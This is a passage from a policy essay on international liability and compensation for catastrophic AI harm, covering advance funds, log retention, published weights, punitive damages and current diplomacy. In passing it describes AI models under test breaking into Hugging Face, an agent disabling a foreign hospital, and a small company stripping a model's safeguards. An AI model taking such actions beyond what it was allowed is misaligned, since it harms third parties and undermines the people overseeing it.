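A fund that collects money in advance can pay bereaved families within weeks, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. If developers instead promise to contribute after a catastrophe, careful ones pay almost nothing in ordinary years and can use their money for other things, including safety research. A small advance fund for deaths and injuries, backed by promises to contribute towards larger losses, would offer both advantages.

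Courts in State A could reach the developer's assets most easily, but courts in the injured states would suit victims better. For a disaster in 40 countries, the strongest case is for an international commission, because it could apply the same rules to everyone, as long as national courts had to enforce its awards.

Finally, a convention should require developers and server companies to keep logs for a fixed period, and to preserve them all after a serious incident. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to harmonise some national rules on fault, as AIhub's *European Union liability rules for artificial intelligence* (2022) explains. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. A convention could have courts presume that a developer's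 model caused the harm if the developer had destroyed the logs and other evidence pointed to the model. Developers would object to the storage costs and the risk to users' privacy, but without logs many victims could not prove their claims.

### Tracing, published models and long supply chains

Even with good logs, investigators may not be able to tell which model did the damage, especially if the attacker ran a stolen copy. A fund could still compensate victims, as with oil spills of unknown origin, and it should be able to recover the money if investigators later find the source.

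Published weights are harder to deal with because the developer cannot monitor copies or switch them off. Llerena leaves liability for such cases to further research, giving the example of a stranger who retrains a published model to cause immense harm. The model bill makes the original developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication. This is much less strict than the space treaty's permanent liability, but supporters of open publication could fairly object that it would still discourage developers from sharing useful models. The five-year limit is also a guess. By then a model may be far behind the best ones, but many hospitals will still be running the same old computers, so it could still do harm. A fund would have to cover catastrophes after the five years.

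Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. Tran describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear but the American developer's is not. Placing all liability on the local company could leave victims with nothing, because small companies in poorer countries may be unable to pay.

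The bill lets a victim collect the full amount from any frontier developer that helped create the model, which can then recover a fair share from the others. But a small company that removed the model's safeguards would usually not count as a frontier developer, because it had never used 10²⁶ FLOP. The original developer would have to pay the victims and then pursue the small company under ordinary law. This is hard on the developer, but it spares the victims from working out who did what.

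### When the money runs out

A fund could pay the bereaved families but not the full $300 billion, so governments would have to decide how much of the rest to cover. Tran finds more support for public money where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. On that view, State A should pay more if it owned the developer.

A severe enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay or claim compensation, and the threat of liability will not deter a developer that a far smaller claim would bankrupt. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that American courts address this risk by awarding punitive damages in smaller accidents. Suppose a developer's carelessness causes $10 million in damage, and the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $300 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $300 million, and a court could add that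 amount to the developer's liability as punitive damages.

The proposed punitive damages would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while courts can still hear the case. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, and under this proposal they would be 30 times the loss. Courts in other countries often do not award punitive damages at all. For the worst catastrophes, the audits and powers to pause development in the safety treaties are more useful than any liability rule.

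### Secrecy

Logs may reveal a developer's trade secrets or a government's intelligence and military activities. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, points out that intrusive monitoring is a serious hurdle for any AI treaty. It proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse instructions that would break an agreed treaty. It also argues that these agents' acts should count as acts of the state that deploys them, which would settle one of the main disputes over legal attribution.

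This might reduce the need for inspections, but it would not replace compensation. If an agent disabled a foreign hospital despite the safeguard, the victims would still need to prove that the agent did it. For liability claims, it would be better to let independent experts examine the logs in private and publish only their findings, such as whether the model attacked a particular network and for how long. Governments would probably still insist on excluding military systems. If they did, a convention should at least let the fund pay victims of an unexplained attack.

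### The United States, China and current diplomacy

Tran thinks that rivalry between the United States and China would make a liability agreement hard to negotiate, and events in late 2026 support this. In November, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account stressed human control, and neither statement mentioned liability.

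The G20, a group of large economies, has also had other priorities. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with what AI could do for productivity and industry. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants a different emphasis. Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He also told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

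Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). That list does not include liability, although incident reports could help victims identify whom to claim against. English lawyers are also exerting little pressure for new liability rules. In August the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that existing contract and tort law would govern most AI harm and was flexible enough to handle new problems (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)).

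The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate over liability. Members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, say there are gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under that act, but the fines do not go to victims.

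Another EU law will help some of them by making producers strictly liable for defective software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply this revised directive. But claimants must still show a defect, and only individuals can claim, so a hospital or bank in the test case could not. The members of parliament therefore have a good argument that Europe needs further rules, even if the AI Act prevents most accidents.

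### Steps that could come before a worldwide convention

The European Union and its neighbours could start with a regional treaty. They already have experience enforcing each other's judgments, and they would have fewer legal differences to settle than a worldwide conference would. The treaty would give their citizens a common right to compensation, but those citizens could collect only from developers with money or business in the region.

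Governments could get around this by making insurance a condition of selling AI in their countries. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that middle powers might tie market access to standards for AI agents, and they could do the same for insurance. A small country acting alone might lose access to useful models, so a group of countries that accounts for a large share of developers' sales would have more leverage. The insurance should also cover models that a developer has not released. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered them.

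Commercial insurers might not offer enough cover, but AI developers could create an insurance pool themselves. Friedman points out that large American law firms run mutual insurance schemes even though they compete with each other. An AI pool could require safety audits and charge riskier members more. It might need an exemption from competition law, since developers would be agreeing on how to run their businesses.

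Suppose ten developers each promised to pay $2 billion after a catastrophe. Paying $1 million to each of the 2,000 bereaved families would leave $18 billion, enough to cover only about 6% of the other losses in the test case. Still, $18 billion is roughly ten times what the revised Brussels nuclear convention provides. Neither the United States nor China would have to ratify anything. Their developers would join to keep selling abroad, so the scheme would not reach a developer with no foreign customers, or a government laboratory.
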